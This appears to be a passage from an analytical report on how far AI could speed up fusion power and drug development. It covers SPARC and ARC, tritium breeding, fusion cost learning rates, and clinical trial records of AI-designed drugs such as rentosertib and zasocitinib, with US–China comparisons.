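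The company sounds more confident than that. In August, Shankland (2026) wrote on the company's site, in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, that SPARC would start in the "coming months". Engineers had tested 13 of its 18 largest magnets and found them almost identical. Operators will begin with a low-power plasma and then raise the power step by step. In February, Mumgaard told Zawya, in *Fusion could anchor future clean energy mix, says CFS CEO*, that he still expected Q to pass 1 in 2027. In late October the company was still aiming to switch SPARC on in 2027, according to UA.News' *CFS to receive $85 million for fusion energy chips*. A start late in the year would leave little time to reach Q above 1 before 2028.

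ARC, a 400-megawatt power plant in Virginia, should follow SPARC. When the company began in March 2018, Mumgaard said it could put fusion power on the grid in 15 years, which *The Guardian view on fusion* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2018) called possibly too optimistic. That meant 2033, and the company still says the early 2030s. But SPARC has slipped, which cuts the time for learning from it from eight years to about six. Volný's Czech article *Harmonogram fúzního reaktoru* reports that the company wants to begin building ARC as early as 2027, once SPARC has produced good results. In June the company published five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics (Proctor, *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant*, 2026). They make the design easier to check, but only SPARC can test many of their predictions.

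Helion fires two rings of plasma into each other, squeezes them with magnets and draws electricity directly from the plasma's push against the magnetic field. It planned to show net electricity with its Polaris prototype in 2024, but Dering and colleagues found no public result confirming that it had done so by February 2026. Helion reported that month that Polaris had fused deuterium and tritium at 150 million degrees. This is progress in physics, but it is little evidence that a plant would produce more electricity than it uses. In September, Helion still planned to supply Microsoft by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026).

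The National Ignition Facility is the only machine to have passed a Q of 1. In its best shot, about 2 megajoules of laser light released 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to make that light, and the facility fires at most a few times a day. According to *Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026), a laser power plant would need about 100 megajoules a shot and 10 to 20 shots a second. At 10 shots a second, it would use 864,000 fuel capsules a day.

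Focused Energy, a German-American company that has taken up the method, has dropped its planned demonstration reactor and now concentrates on lasers that it can also sell for other uses, such as inspecting containers of nuclear waste. Another company, Pacific Fusion, crushes its capsules with electrical pulses instead of lasers and recently broke ground on a test facility in New Mexico.

ITER has had the worst delays. Its early budget was about $5 billion, but it has now cost more than $22 billion, according to Spider's Web's *Fuzja jądrowa to ślepa uliczka. Koniec marzeń o darmowej energii* (2026), a Polish article. In an older letter to Inference, an MIT scientist whose laboratory had helped design ITER expected it to use tritium fuel by about the mid-2030s, several years before the date now planned. Seven partners, including China, Russia and the United States, share the work and make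 many of the parts, so ITER is a poor guide to how fast a single determined country could build.

China's BEST, in the city of Hefei, may be a better one. Construction began in 2023, and the official plan is to finish the machine by the end of 2027 and generate some electricity as a demonstration around 2030. If both projects keep to schedule, BEST and SPARC will be ready within a year of each other.

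Japan and the European Union jointly run JT-60SA, the largest tokamak now in operation. It cannot use tritium, so it will never produce net energy. In 2025 the Japanese government brought its target for fusion electricity forward to the 2030s, but it has not yet begun to build a machine that could meet that target. The German engineering academy acatech considers it unlikely that any country will have a fusion power plant before 2045.

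### Materials that survive the neutrons

AI helps control plasmas and plan experiments, but several later steps, such as proving that a power plant's wall will last, depend on physical processes that take a fixed time.

A fusion neutron carries about seven times the energy of a typical fission neutron. When it hits steel, it knocks atoms out of their places. Engineers measure this damage in displacements per atom, the number of times the average atom is knocked out of place. The inner wall of a fusion power plant might accumulate 20 in a year of continuous running, while ITER's wall will accumulate about 3 in its whole life. The neutrons also turn some of the steel's atoms into other elements, including helium, which makes the metal brittle. Fission reactors can produce the same displacements but far less helium.

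No laboratory has a source of fusion-like neutrons strong enough to test materials for a power plant. Spain and its European partners are building such a source, IFMIF-DONES, near Granada, and it should start operating in the 2030s. It will damage small samples about as fast as a power plant would, so testing a steel for a five-year life will take about five years.

AI could search for better alloys and reduce the number of samples to be tested. If the search takes 2 years and the neutron exposure that follows takes 5, making the search ten times faster cuts the total from 7 years to 5.2. Simulations could shorten the exposure too, but only after neutron tests had confirmed their accuracy.

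Commonwealth's early design for ARC lets operators lift out the whole inner vessel and replace it every year or two, so the wall only has to last that long. They can then examine each old vessel and improve the next. This would allow a first plant to open sooner, but operators would have to shut it down regularly and keep paying for new vessels.

### Tritium

Tritium hardly exists in nature and decays by about 5.5% a year, so a power plant has to make its own. A plant that produces a gigawatt of fusion power burns about 56 kilograms of tritium in a year of continuous running. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus, which has a mass of 5.01 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms, and releases 17.6 million electronvolts, or 2.82 × 10⁻¹² joules. Over the year the plant releases 3.16 × 10¹⁶ joules, which takes 1.12 × 10²⁸ reactions.

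The world's civilian stock of tritium is around 25 to 30 kilograms, nearly all of it a by-product of heavy-water fission reactors, most of them in Canada. A plant of ARC's size would need to produce roughly a gigawatt of fusion power to deliver 400 megawatts of electricity, and would burn the entire stock in about six months.

A fusion plant would make its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with a blanket of lithium. A neutron that strikes lithium-6, the lighter of the metal's two natural forms, splits it into tritium and helium. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, but some neutrons miss the lithium, so designers add beryllium or lead, which release two neutrons for each one they absorb. The plant also has to recover the tritium from the blanket before much of it decays or leaks. Laboratories have tested parts of this process, but nobody has run a fusion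 machine that breeds its own fuel.

Breeding also limits how fast an industry can grow, because every new plant needs tritium to start. Suppose a plant of ARC's size runs for three quarters of the year, burning 42 kilograms of tritium, and a new plant needs 5 kilograms to start. Each plant would have to breed about 7% more tritium than it burns to supply one other within two years. With a 5% surplus, it would take almost three years. Designers mostly hope for a surplus of 5% to 15%, so a blanket that bred slightly less tritium than expected would slow the whole build-out.

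Helion plans to avoid the breeding blanket by fusing deuterium with helium-3, a light form of helium. That reaction needs a much hotter plasma. Helium-3 is also very scarce, so Helion would have to make it from deuterium in its own machines.

### Tape, licences and construction

SPARC and ARC can be small because their magnets use high-temperature superconductors, which carry very large currents and so make stronger fields. Manufacturers deposit the superconductor in thin layers on metal tape. Commonwealth has ordered more than 10,000 kilometres of this tape from the Japanese company Fujikura, which is enlarging its factories to meet demand, according to Volný. The first deliveries are for the plant in Virginia.

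If each 400-megawatt plant needed 10,000 kilometres of tape, 125 plants, or 50 gigawatts, would need 1.25 million kilometres. AI could help find faults in the tape or raise the yield of a production line, but someone still has to build the factories and will want firm orders first.

Licensing looks easier for fusion than for fission in the United States. In 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose to regulate fusion plants much as it does particle accelerators, because fusion plants cannot melt down and hold far less radioactive material than fission reactors. Congress wrote this approach into law the following year. Virginia's regulators can therefore license ARC. The plant also has to join the grid, and Commonwealth was the first fusion company to apply for a connection to PJM, which runs the largest wholesale electricity market in the United States.

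After that comes ordinary heavy construction, such as pouring concrete, welding pipes and installing turbines. If ARC's builders start in 2027 and finish in 2033, they will have built the first plant of its kind in six years, less time than the most recent American fission plants took.

### How fast costs might fall

Most hopes for cheap fusion rest on learning. The learning rate is the percentage by which a technology's cost falls each time its total installed capacity doubles. If the first plant costs C and the rate is x, the nth plant costs

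C × (1 − x)ᵈ, where 2ᵈ = n

Lingxi Tang, Tobias Schmidt and two colleagues at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, estimated the rate for fusion in *Nature Energy* in March 2026. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so they had no cost history. Instead, they asked fusion experts to rate future plants by size, complexity and the need to adapt each one to its site, and compared the ratings with technologies whose cost histories they knew. Large, complex and customised products have usually become cheaper slowly. The team estimated 2% to 8%, whereas earlier studies had assumed 8% to 20%, according to Flanakin's *Is Fusion Finally Overcoming Its Challenges?*. The rate is 23% for solar modules, 20% for lithium-ion batteries and 12% for onshore wind. For fission it is 2%, according to Spider's Web.

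Tang said in IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost* that this was the first range for fusion with evidence behind it. The evidence is indirect, since the range rests on the assumption that fusion will behave like other technologies with the same three features. The range is still better founded than the assumptions it replaces, most of which were not based on any comparison.

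Böhnlein and colleagues pooled 56 studies of fusion costs from 1975 to 2024. They drew 10,000 random combinations of construction and maintenance costs from the range in those studies. For each combination, they calculated the levelised cost, which is the average price at which a plant must sell its electricity to cover its lifetime costs. The typical result, in 2018 dollars, was $207 per megawatt-hour for a first magnetic fusion plant, $115 for the tenth, and $110 for the tenth laser fusion plant.

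Those figures are fusion researchers' expectations, which may prove wrong. Construction costs would need a learning rate of almost 20% to fall from an average of $12,592 per kilowatt of capacity for the first plant to $6,086 for the tenth. Böhnlein and colleagues consider this infeasible because fission's learning rate has been between 2% and 15% in good periods, and its costs have risen in bad ones. They derive an even higher rate for laser fusion, 30%, but nobody had published a cost for a first laser plant, so they assumed it would be 30% above the magnetic figure.

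(They also describe 8% to 20% as the range that Tang's team found feasible. Both Flanakin and Sabine, in *Costly Fusion, Measuring Breakthroughs, Sunlight on Demand, and UAPs*, give it as the range that the team rejected.)

The learning rate matters more than almost anything else. The next table starts from the average cost of a first plant and applies three learning rates. Its last column uses a threshold of $4,000 per kilowatt. In a European study that MIT summarises, fusion supplies up to 30% of Europe's electricity by 2100 if plants cost less than that.

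| Learning rate | Tenth plant, per kW | 128th plant, per kW | Plants needed to reach $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $11,800 | $10,900 | Out of reach |
| 8% | $9,500 | $7,000 | About 14,000 |
| 20% | $6,000 | $2,600 | About 35 |

The starting price could be too high or too low. The average for first plants includes ITER and a similar Chinese design, which are expensive research machines, so a commercial plant might start at a lower price. But Böhnlein and colleagues leave out the costs of waste, decommissioning and replacement parts, partly to avoid counting maintenance twice. A plant that needs a new vessel every year or two could cost much more to run than they assume.

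Killeen (2026) is more hopeful in *The Economics of Fusion Energy*, a paper from Duke University. In its simulation, the first plant is more expensive, at $313 per megawatt-hour, but the cost falls to $45 for a mature plant, which would compete with solar and wind. Reaching $45 would take about 400 plants if the whole cost fell by 20% each time the number of plants built doubled, but more than ten million if it fell by 8%.

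Dering and colleagues are the most sceptical and expect no fusion power in the foreseeable future. They compared four leading companies against public projects and argue that private firms are moving towards parts they can sell soon, such as magnets and lasers. They want Germany to direct its research money towards such parts rather than towards building the first power plant.

The case is strong for Focused Energy but weaker for Commonwealth. A company can sell components to pay for a reactor, and Commonwealth sells magnets while spending billions of dollars on SPARC and preparing a site for ARC. The review also does not independently confirm the cost study, because four of the five people who wrote *Too cheap to meter?* worked on both.

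### What the companies answer

In a Reuters interview that Flanakin quotes, Mumgaard responded that the ETH study's authors had no connection with fusion and had not contacted anyone building "anything". He said that the costs of all his company's components were falling along well-known industrial trends, and that what mattered was how quickly a company could manufacture and install plants. He remained confident that power bills in Virginia would include fusion in the 2030s.

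The ETH team's distance from the fusion industry is hardly a fault when they are checking its promises, and they did consult fusion experts. Mumgaard's point about factories is stronger. Commonwealth has now made more than a dozen nearly identical magnets, and such work does tend to get cheaper with practice. But a power plant also needs foundations, buildings, pipes and turbines. Suppose that factory-made parts account for half the plant's cost and get 20% cheaper each time the total number built doubles, while site work accounts for the other half and gets only 2% cheaper. After seven doublings, the plant would cost 54% of the original price, about the same as if all its costs had fallen by 8% per doubling. Mumgaard could therefore be right that magnets will get cheaper quickly, even if the ETH team is right that whole plants will do so more slowly.

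Dennis Whyte, an MIT professor who co-founded Commonwealth, and his colleague Andrew Lo accept that the industry has to face the question. MIT Sloan's *MIT researchers tackle the economic realities of fusion power* (2026) describes their proposed test, "economic Q", which is the money a plant earns divided by the money spent on it. Like scientific gain, it has to exceed 1. It depends on ten quantities, including how long components last and how efficiently the plant turns fusion energy into something it can sell. A company using the test has to state values for these quantities, though the test doesn't determine what they will be. Lo expects fusion to get cheaper with practice, as genome sequencing did, though "maybe not to the same degree".

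### How long a build-out would take

Suppose that ARC opens on time and that fusion then grows very fast, with American capacity doubling every two years.

| Year | Capacity (GW) |
|---|---|
| 2033 | 0.4 |
| 2035 | 0.8 |
| 2037 | 1.6 |
| 2039 | 3.2 |
| 2041 | 6.4 |
| 2043 | 12.8 |
| 2045 | 25.6 |
| 2047 | 51.2 |

Fusion capacity does not pass 50 gigawatts until 2047. Average American demand is about 500 gigawatts, so the plants would then supply about a tenth of it if they never stopped, and less than 8% if they ran three quarters of the time, as the cost studies assume.

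The result depends mostly on the doubling time. Capacity would pass 50 gigawatts in 2040 if it doubled every year, and in 2054 if it doubled every three years. Opening the first plant a year earlier or later moves that date by only a year. If AI brought ARC forward to 2030, capacity would pass 50 gigawatts in 2044, while a first plant in 2045, the earliest date that acatech thinks likely, would delay this to 2059. Opening four plants together instead of one would save four years, but all four would have to be built before anyone had run a plant of that design.

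Doubling every two years is demanding but not impossible. World solar capacity doubled a little more slowly in the 2010s, even though solar panels are small, simple and quick to install. Mumgaard prefers the comparison with France, which switched to nuclear power in about two decades. France brought more than 50 gigawatts of fission into service in the 13 years after its first large standard reactor opened in 1977, slightly faster than fusion grows in this example. But France bought the original design from an American company that had already built it elsewhere.

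Cost could also slow the growth of fusion power. With a learning rate of 8%, the plants that open between 2045 and 2047 would cost roughly $190 billion. Private investors will not spend that much on plants whose electricity costs more than the alternatives, so an expensive first generation might never lead to a second unless a government paid for it.

### The United States and China

The United States leads in private investment in fusion. More than 80 companies work on fusion, most of them American. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) says it has raised $4 billion, about 30% of all the capital fusion companies have ever raised, which implies a world total of about $13 billion. Commonwealth has sold over half of ARC's future output to Google and the Italian energy company Eni.

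China relies more on the state. POWER Magazine estimates China's public and government-directed investment at $6.5 billion to $13 billion, a wide range that reflects how little outsiders know. The upper end would match all private investment in fusion worldwide. American officials have estimated Chinese public spending at about $1.5 billion a year, nearly twice the fusion science budget of the US Department of Energy. The US government has begun to copy the approach on a small scale. In October the Department of Commerce awarded Commonwealth $85 million for power electronics and took a stake in the company.

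State backing can lower the price of fusion power without an advance in physics, because most of the cost comes from building the plant with borrowed money. Böhnlein and colleagues calculated that reducing the cost of capital from 7% to 5% or 3% would make electricity 19% to 38% cheaper. A Chinese state bank could offer such terms more easily than a New York pension fund, though the American government could guarantee the loans.

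Neither the United States nor China controls every supplier. Commonwealth depends on Japan for superconducting tape, and most tritium for sale comes from Canada. Those dependencies are tolerable while both countries remain American allies. China makes its own tape and can enrich lithium-6, which American plants stopped doing in 1963. It also dominates the refining of the rare earths in the tape, and in 2025 it restricted exports of two of them, yttrium and gadolinium. A magnet needs only small amounts, so stockpiles could reduce the threat.

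China probably builds faster than the United States. It will have built BEST in about four years if it finishes on schedule, while SPARC will have taken six. The comparison is rough because the two machines differ in size and use different magnets. The difference is larger for power plants. China has about 30 fission reactors under construction and usually finishes one in five to six years, so it has crews, forges and project managers that it could move to fusion. The United States' only comparable recent experience is building the two reactors at Vogtle, which were finished late.

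Chinese officials want an industrial prototype by 2035, about two years after ARC's original date. If both countries met their targets and then doubled capacity every two years, the United States would have 51 gigawatts of fusion capacity in 2047 and China would have 26. The extra 25 gigawatts would meet about 5% of American electricity demand. The solar panels that China installed in 2024 produce almost twice as much power as that.

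## Clinical trials and pipeline records of drugs designed with AI

Nobody can tell whether a drug works until doctors have given it to patients. Companies have put dozens of candidates found with AI into human trials since 2015, so there is now a count of successes and failures. Fusion has no such record yet, and nobody can tell whether a fusion plant will be profitable until engineers have built one.

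### What AI does at each stage

Drug discovery usually begins with a target, a protein or other molecule in the body that a drug could block or activate to change the course of a disease. AI software searches for targets by combining biological measurements with published research. Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed company, used this method to look for a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. According to *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*, Insilico trained its software on genetic and chemical data from patients and on text such as papers and trial reports. The company then filtered the results for proteins that a small molecule could probably block and for which a new drug would be patentable. The search led to TNIK, an enzyme that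 passes signals inside cells.

Chemists then need to know the target's shape. AlphaFold and similar systems predict it from the protein's sequence, which can save months of laboratory work. But many proteins change shape, and a single predicted shape may lack the pocket where a drug would bind. TNIK was a convenient target in this respect. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that Insilico's approach works when a protein mostly keeps one shape that a drug can bind to.

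Generative models propose new molecules to fit a pocket in the target protein. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the software produced molecules for TNIK that form a weak chemical bond with a specific point on the protein, and added a water-repelling group to fill a deep part of the pocket. Other models estimate whether a molecule will damage the liver, disturb the heart's rhythm or leave the body too quickly. These models are trained on earlier test results, so they are most reliable for molecules that resemble known ones, and they do not replace animal tests.

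AI has a smaller role once trials begin. It can search health records for people who meet a trial's entry rules and read scans and tissue samples. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) qualified its first AI tool for use in drug trials. The tool helps pathologists score liver biopsies.

### Rentosertib

Insilico's TNIK drug, rentosertib, is the best test so far because AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) reports that the work from finding the target to naming a candidate took roughly 18 months. Insilico puts the industry average at 2.5 to 4 years in Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, while *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives 3 to 5 years, so the saving is somewhere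 between one and three and a half years. Insilico also claims to have spent only about $150,000, but *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* warns that both the time and the cost are the industry's own figures.

After a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers, researchers tested the drug in patients. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a small phase 2 trial at 21 Chinese hospitals. The investigators randomly assigned 71 patients, about 18 per group, to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. People with this disease normally lose capacity over time.

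Patients on the highest dose, 60 milligrams once a day, gained 98.4 millilitres on average, with a 95% range of 10.9 to 185.9. Those on placebo lost 20.3 millilitres, with a range from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. A gap of about 119 millilitres would matter to patients if it were real. A rough calculation from those two ranges puts the true gap anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 250 millilitres, so chance could still explain it. The 98.4 millilitres is the change from the patients' own starting point, although some accounts call it a significant gain over placebo. The data on quality of life were largely inconclusive, although patients on the highest dose coughed less.

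Phase 3 began in September 2026. It should enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and treat them for 52 weeks, as Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports. The lead investigator told Insilico Medicine (2026) that approval would take three to four years from the start of phase 3 if all went well. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results, so approval is more likely in 2030 than in 2029.

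Insilico chose its candidate in early 2021. If the drug is approved in mid-2030, discovery will have taken a year and a half and the later stages nine and a half years. If discovery had taken four years, the whole project would have taken 13.5 years instead of 11, so AI would have made it 1.2 times as fast.

### Zasocitinib and the meaning of "AI-designed"

Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is closer to reaching American patients. It blocks TYK2, a protein that drives inflammation. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the drug and sold it to the Japanese company Takeda for $4 billion upfront in a deal announced in 2022.

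Takeda ran two phase 3 trials in 21 countries, with 693 and 1,108 patients. Both compared zasocitinib with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill. After 16 weeks, 71% and 69% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% and 13% on placebo and 32% and 30% on apremilast. Another trial, which Takeda reported in *Zasocitinib Delivered Superior Efficacy Versus Deucravacitinib in New Phase 3 Head-to-Head Results* (2026), compared it with deucravacitinib, an approved drug that blocks the same protein. Skin cleared completely in 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib and 13.9% on deucravacitinib. These trials are large, and their results leave little doubt that zasocitinib works. The FDA should decide on its approval in the first quarter of 2027.

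Whether AI deserves the credit is much less clear. Biologists already knew the target, and Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* calls the pill AI-designed without qualification, but Nimbus's head of research said "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

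Nobody has agreed how much AI a drug needs to earn the label, and the best-known candidates used it in very different ways.

| Drug | Disease | What AI contributed | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Lung fibrosis | Chose the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3 in China |
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped to assess compounds for a known target | FDA decision due in early 2027 |
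| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Tuned an antibody to bind tightly and last longer | Phase 3, results due from late 2028 |
| Mprosevir | COVID-19 | Narrowed over 100 molecules to nine | Conditional approval in China |
| REC-994 | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Helped to pick out an existing compound | Dropped in 2025 |

As of 18 November 2026, when AIAIAI.FYI last checked, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. China has approved a drug that its developers call AI-assisted. Global Times' *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* describes how researchers at Westlake University found the drug, Mprosevir. They screened 49 billion compounds, each tagged with a DNA barcode, and found more than 100 promising molecules. An AI model cut these to nine in a few days, and six of the nine worked well in tests. The model saved the team much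 laboratory work, but the screening had already ruled out nearly all the compounds.

Mprosevir went from candidate to the end of its trials in three and a half years, which is very fast. COVID-19 is unusually quick to study, since patients are numerous and most recover within days. Other antiviral pills for it had also been available since late 2021, so China gained little strategically from the approval.

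### Failures

Recursion, an American company, trains AI to recognise diseased cells in microscope images and to find compounds that make them look healthy again. Early work of this kind produced REC-994, a drug for cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain and can bleed. The company randomly assigned patients to receive 200 milligrams of the drug, 400 milligrams or a placebo for 12 months. Patients could then join an extension in which everyone received the drug.

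The first results looked encouraging, with the malformations shrinking in 50% of patients on the higher dose and 28% of those on placebo, according to RTTNews' *Recursion Presents Promising Phase 2 Data for REC-994 in CCM*. But the improvement did not last into the trial's extension. The strongest sign that the drug did not work was that it failed to help patients who switched from placebo to the higher dose. Recursion found no significant improvement in brain scans or in how well patients could function, and it dropped the drug in May 2025.

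Other candidates have failed for different reasons. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics used AI to find a treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug failed to get beyond an early trial. DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, appeared safe in phase 1, but its developers dropped it. *AI in Drug Discovery* adds that Exscientia, a British company, stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that drugs acting on the same target would do little, a problem that better chemistry would not have solved.

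### Success rates so far

The standard count comes from a 2024 study by Madura Jayatunga of Boston Consulting Group and colleagues, which followed the drugs of companies built around AI. According to the summary in *Redefining drug discovery*, 24 of their molecules had completed phase 1 by the end of 2023, and 21 (88%) had succeeded. The historical rate for phase 1 is 40% to 65%. In phase 2 the success rate was about 40%, which Jayatunga's team considered ordinary, though it was based on only about ten molecules.

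A plausible reason for the difference is that passing phase 1 depends mostly on the molecule, while passing phase 2 also depends on whether acting on the target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI has become good at making molecules with good drug properties but has not yet reduced the risk that the biological idea behind a drug is wrong.

Andreas Bender and colleagues doubt that even the phase 1 result shows much about AI. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, they object that most AI programmes work on established targets and familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. A fair comparison would match each AI drug with a conventional drug for a similar target. The count also mixes in vaccines, antibodies and old drugs that AI matched to new diseases. Those old drugs already have years of safety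 data, so they should pass phase 1 easily.

The samples are also small. In phase 1, 21 successes out of 24 are compatible with a true success rate from about 69% to 96%, and the lower end is close to the 70% that the FDA gives for all phase 1 drugs. In phase 2, four successes out of ten would be compatible with a rate from 17% to 69%.

Later reports disagree. A 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, found that AI compounds were progressing through trials at much the same rate as others. The most recent report, PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* (November 2026), found that 45% of drugs from AI-focused biotechnology companies advanced from phase 2, compared with 29% across the industry, though on limited data.

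This disagreement is partly about the benchmark. Jayatunga's team called 40% ordinary because the historical average it used was also about 40%. Against an average of 29%, the same result would look like an improvement. To show reliably that AI raises the rate from 29% to 45%, researchers would need about 70 completed phase 2 trials. Because phase 2 can take two years, they may not have an answer until close to the end of the decade.

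### What happens to 100 candidates

BIO, an American biotechnology trade group, found that between 2011 and 2020, of the drugs entering each phase, 52% passed phase 1, 28.9% passed phase 2 and 57.8% passed phase 3. Regulators approved 90.6% of those that remained. Multiplied together, these rates give an overall success rate of 7.9%, the same figure as in *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. The table shows how many of 100 candidates remain after each step.

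| Assumption | After phase 1 | After phase 2 | After phase 3 | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical rates | 52 | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| Phase 1 rate rises to 85% | 85 | 25 | 14 | 13 |
| Phase 2 rate rises to 45% | 52 | 23 | 14 | 12 |
| Both | 85 | 38 | 22 | 20 |

Raising the phase 1 success rate to 85% would increase approvals from about 8 to 13 per 100 candidates. The industry would gain a lot, but no single drug would arrive sooner, because each would still go through the same trials. Patients with a particular disease might benefit earlier on average, since fewer teams would have to start again after a failure.

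With more drugs passing phase 1, 85 would enter phase 2 instead of 52, and companies would need 63% more patients and money for that phase. Sixty drugs would fail there instead of 37, and a failure in phase 2 costs far more than one in phase 1.

The gain in approvals depends on the success rates assumed for each phase. The FDA's are about 70% for phase 1, 33% for phase 2, and 25% to 30% for phase 3. At those rates, raising phase 1 success to 85% would add only one or two approvals per 100 candidates. The FDA's and BIO's figures differ most for phase 3, probably because they count different things.

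### Why trials take so long

Lack of knowledge about disease is the hardest bottleneck to remove. A model can learn only from what biologists have measured, and for diseases such as ALS nobody knows which measurements matter. A failed phase 2 trial adds to knowledge of the disease, but the trial takes years.

Patients are also hard to find. Rein Therapeutics (2026) is testing an inhaled drug for lung fibrosis and needs about 120 patients. It announced the first dose in early March 2026, with five American hospitals taking part, and had enrolled 16 patients by 11 June. At that pace it would finish enrolling in spring 2028, though it hopes to finish by mid-2027 by expanding to as many as 50 sites. AI could find eligible patients faster, but it cannot increase their number, and several companies are competing for them. Rein's trial, rentosertib's phase 3 and two other recent phase 3 trials in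 lung fibrosis need about 2,800 patients in total.

Lung function declines slowly and varies from day to day, so in a short trial random variation can easily look like a benefit. Investigators therefore have to keep following patients after the last one has joined. Celea Therapeutics began one such trial in 2026. It will enrol about 1,100 people in more than 30 countries, follow each for 52 weeks, and report in the second half of 2029.

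Amodei is only partly right that better drugs would pass trials faster because their effects are easier to see. Zasocitinib's effect is so large that about 15 patients in each group would usually be enough to show it. Takeda still tested it in nearly 3,000 people and followed many of them for a year, partly to check its safety. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, a company has to treat about 3,000 people, however effective the drug is.

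The last steps are regulatory review and manufacturing. The FDA aims to decide on a new drug within ten months of accepting a standard application, or within six months under priority review. Simple pills are easy to make in large quantities, but injected drugs may need new factories. Novo Nordisk's weight-loss injection Wegovy was in short supply in the United States from 2022 until early 2025, even though the company was spending billions of dollars on production.

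### Ways to shorten trials

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that stands in for the benefit patients want, such as a shrinking tumour in place of a longer life. If regulators had accepted 12 weeks of lung function as proof, rentosertib's phase 3 could follow each patient for 40 fewer weeks. But surrogates can be misleading. For REC-994, shrinking malformations seemed a reasonable surrogate, and the drug looked promising at 12 months.

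Cancer drugs provide a larger test, because the FDA has approved many of them early based on surrogates. Ian Liu and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2024 that, of 46 such approvals with more than five years of follow-up, only 20 had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life in later trials. Patients received the successful drugs years sooner, but they also received many that may not have helped. AI could find surrogates that predict outcomes more accurately, but researchers would still need long trials to validate them.

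Adaptive trials let investigators change the plan as results arrive, for example by dropping a weak dose or adding a new drug. The British RECOVERY trial used this approach for COVID-19 and showed within about three months that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. It was this fast because hospitals were full of patients and the outcome, death within 28 days, came quickly. Early data are much less informative when a disease progresses slowly.

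It may also mislead. Bristol Myers Squibb tested two doses of admilparant, another lung fibrosis drug, in about 1,255 people for 52 weeks. The lower dose significantly improved lung function compared with placebo, but the higher one missed statistical significance, according to Johnson (2026), in *ALOFT-IPF*. Many researchers would have expected the reverse, so an investigator who had to drop one dose early might have wrongly kept the higher one.

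In June 2025 the FDA announced a scheme under which it promises decisions on selected drugs in one to two months. This saves at most about a year, because review is a small part of the time it takes to develop a drug.

Together these remedies would make a significant difference. Suppose a phase 3 trial takes 24 months to recruit patients, 12 months to follow the last patient enrolled, and 6 months to analyse the results and file for approval. If review takes another 10 months, the total is 52 months.

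| Change | Months saved |
|---|---|
| Twice as many hospitals, so recruitment takes half as long | 12 |
| 12 weeks of follow-up instead of 52 | 9 |
| Review in 2 months instead of 10 | 8 |
| All three | 29 |

A saving of 29 months is about as much as AI saves when it cuts discovery from four years to a year and a half. None of the three changes requires better AI, so a country behind in AI could adopt them first. The shorter follow-up is the riskiest of the three because the government would be accepting weaker evidence.

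### The United States and China

China has become very fast at the stages of drug development that AI does not speed up much. GlobalData, a market research firm, counted more than 7,100 clinical trials registered in China in 2024 and about 6,000 in the United States. These totals are a poor measure of quality because they include small studies and trials of traditional remedies, but they show that China has the hospitals and patients to test many drugs.

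Early trials also start quickly in China. In September 2025 China's drug regulator introduced a 30-working-day review for applications to test certain innovative drugs, half the previous limit. The FDA has long allowed trials to begin 30 calendar days after an application unless it objects, so the change largely removed a Chinese disadvantage. China's advantage probably comes from its large hospitals, which can enrol many patients at one site, and from rules that let doctors run some early studies without the national regulator's approval.

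The progress of a single drug, rentosertib, can be compared in China and the United States. Its Chinese phase 2 trial finished with 71 patients and led to a phase 3 trial, while *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* still lists a similar American trial of 60 patients as upcoming. One case cannot show how much of this difference is due to the country and how much to the company's own priorities.

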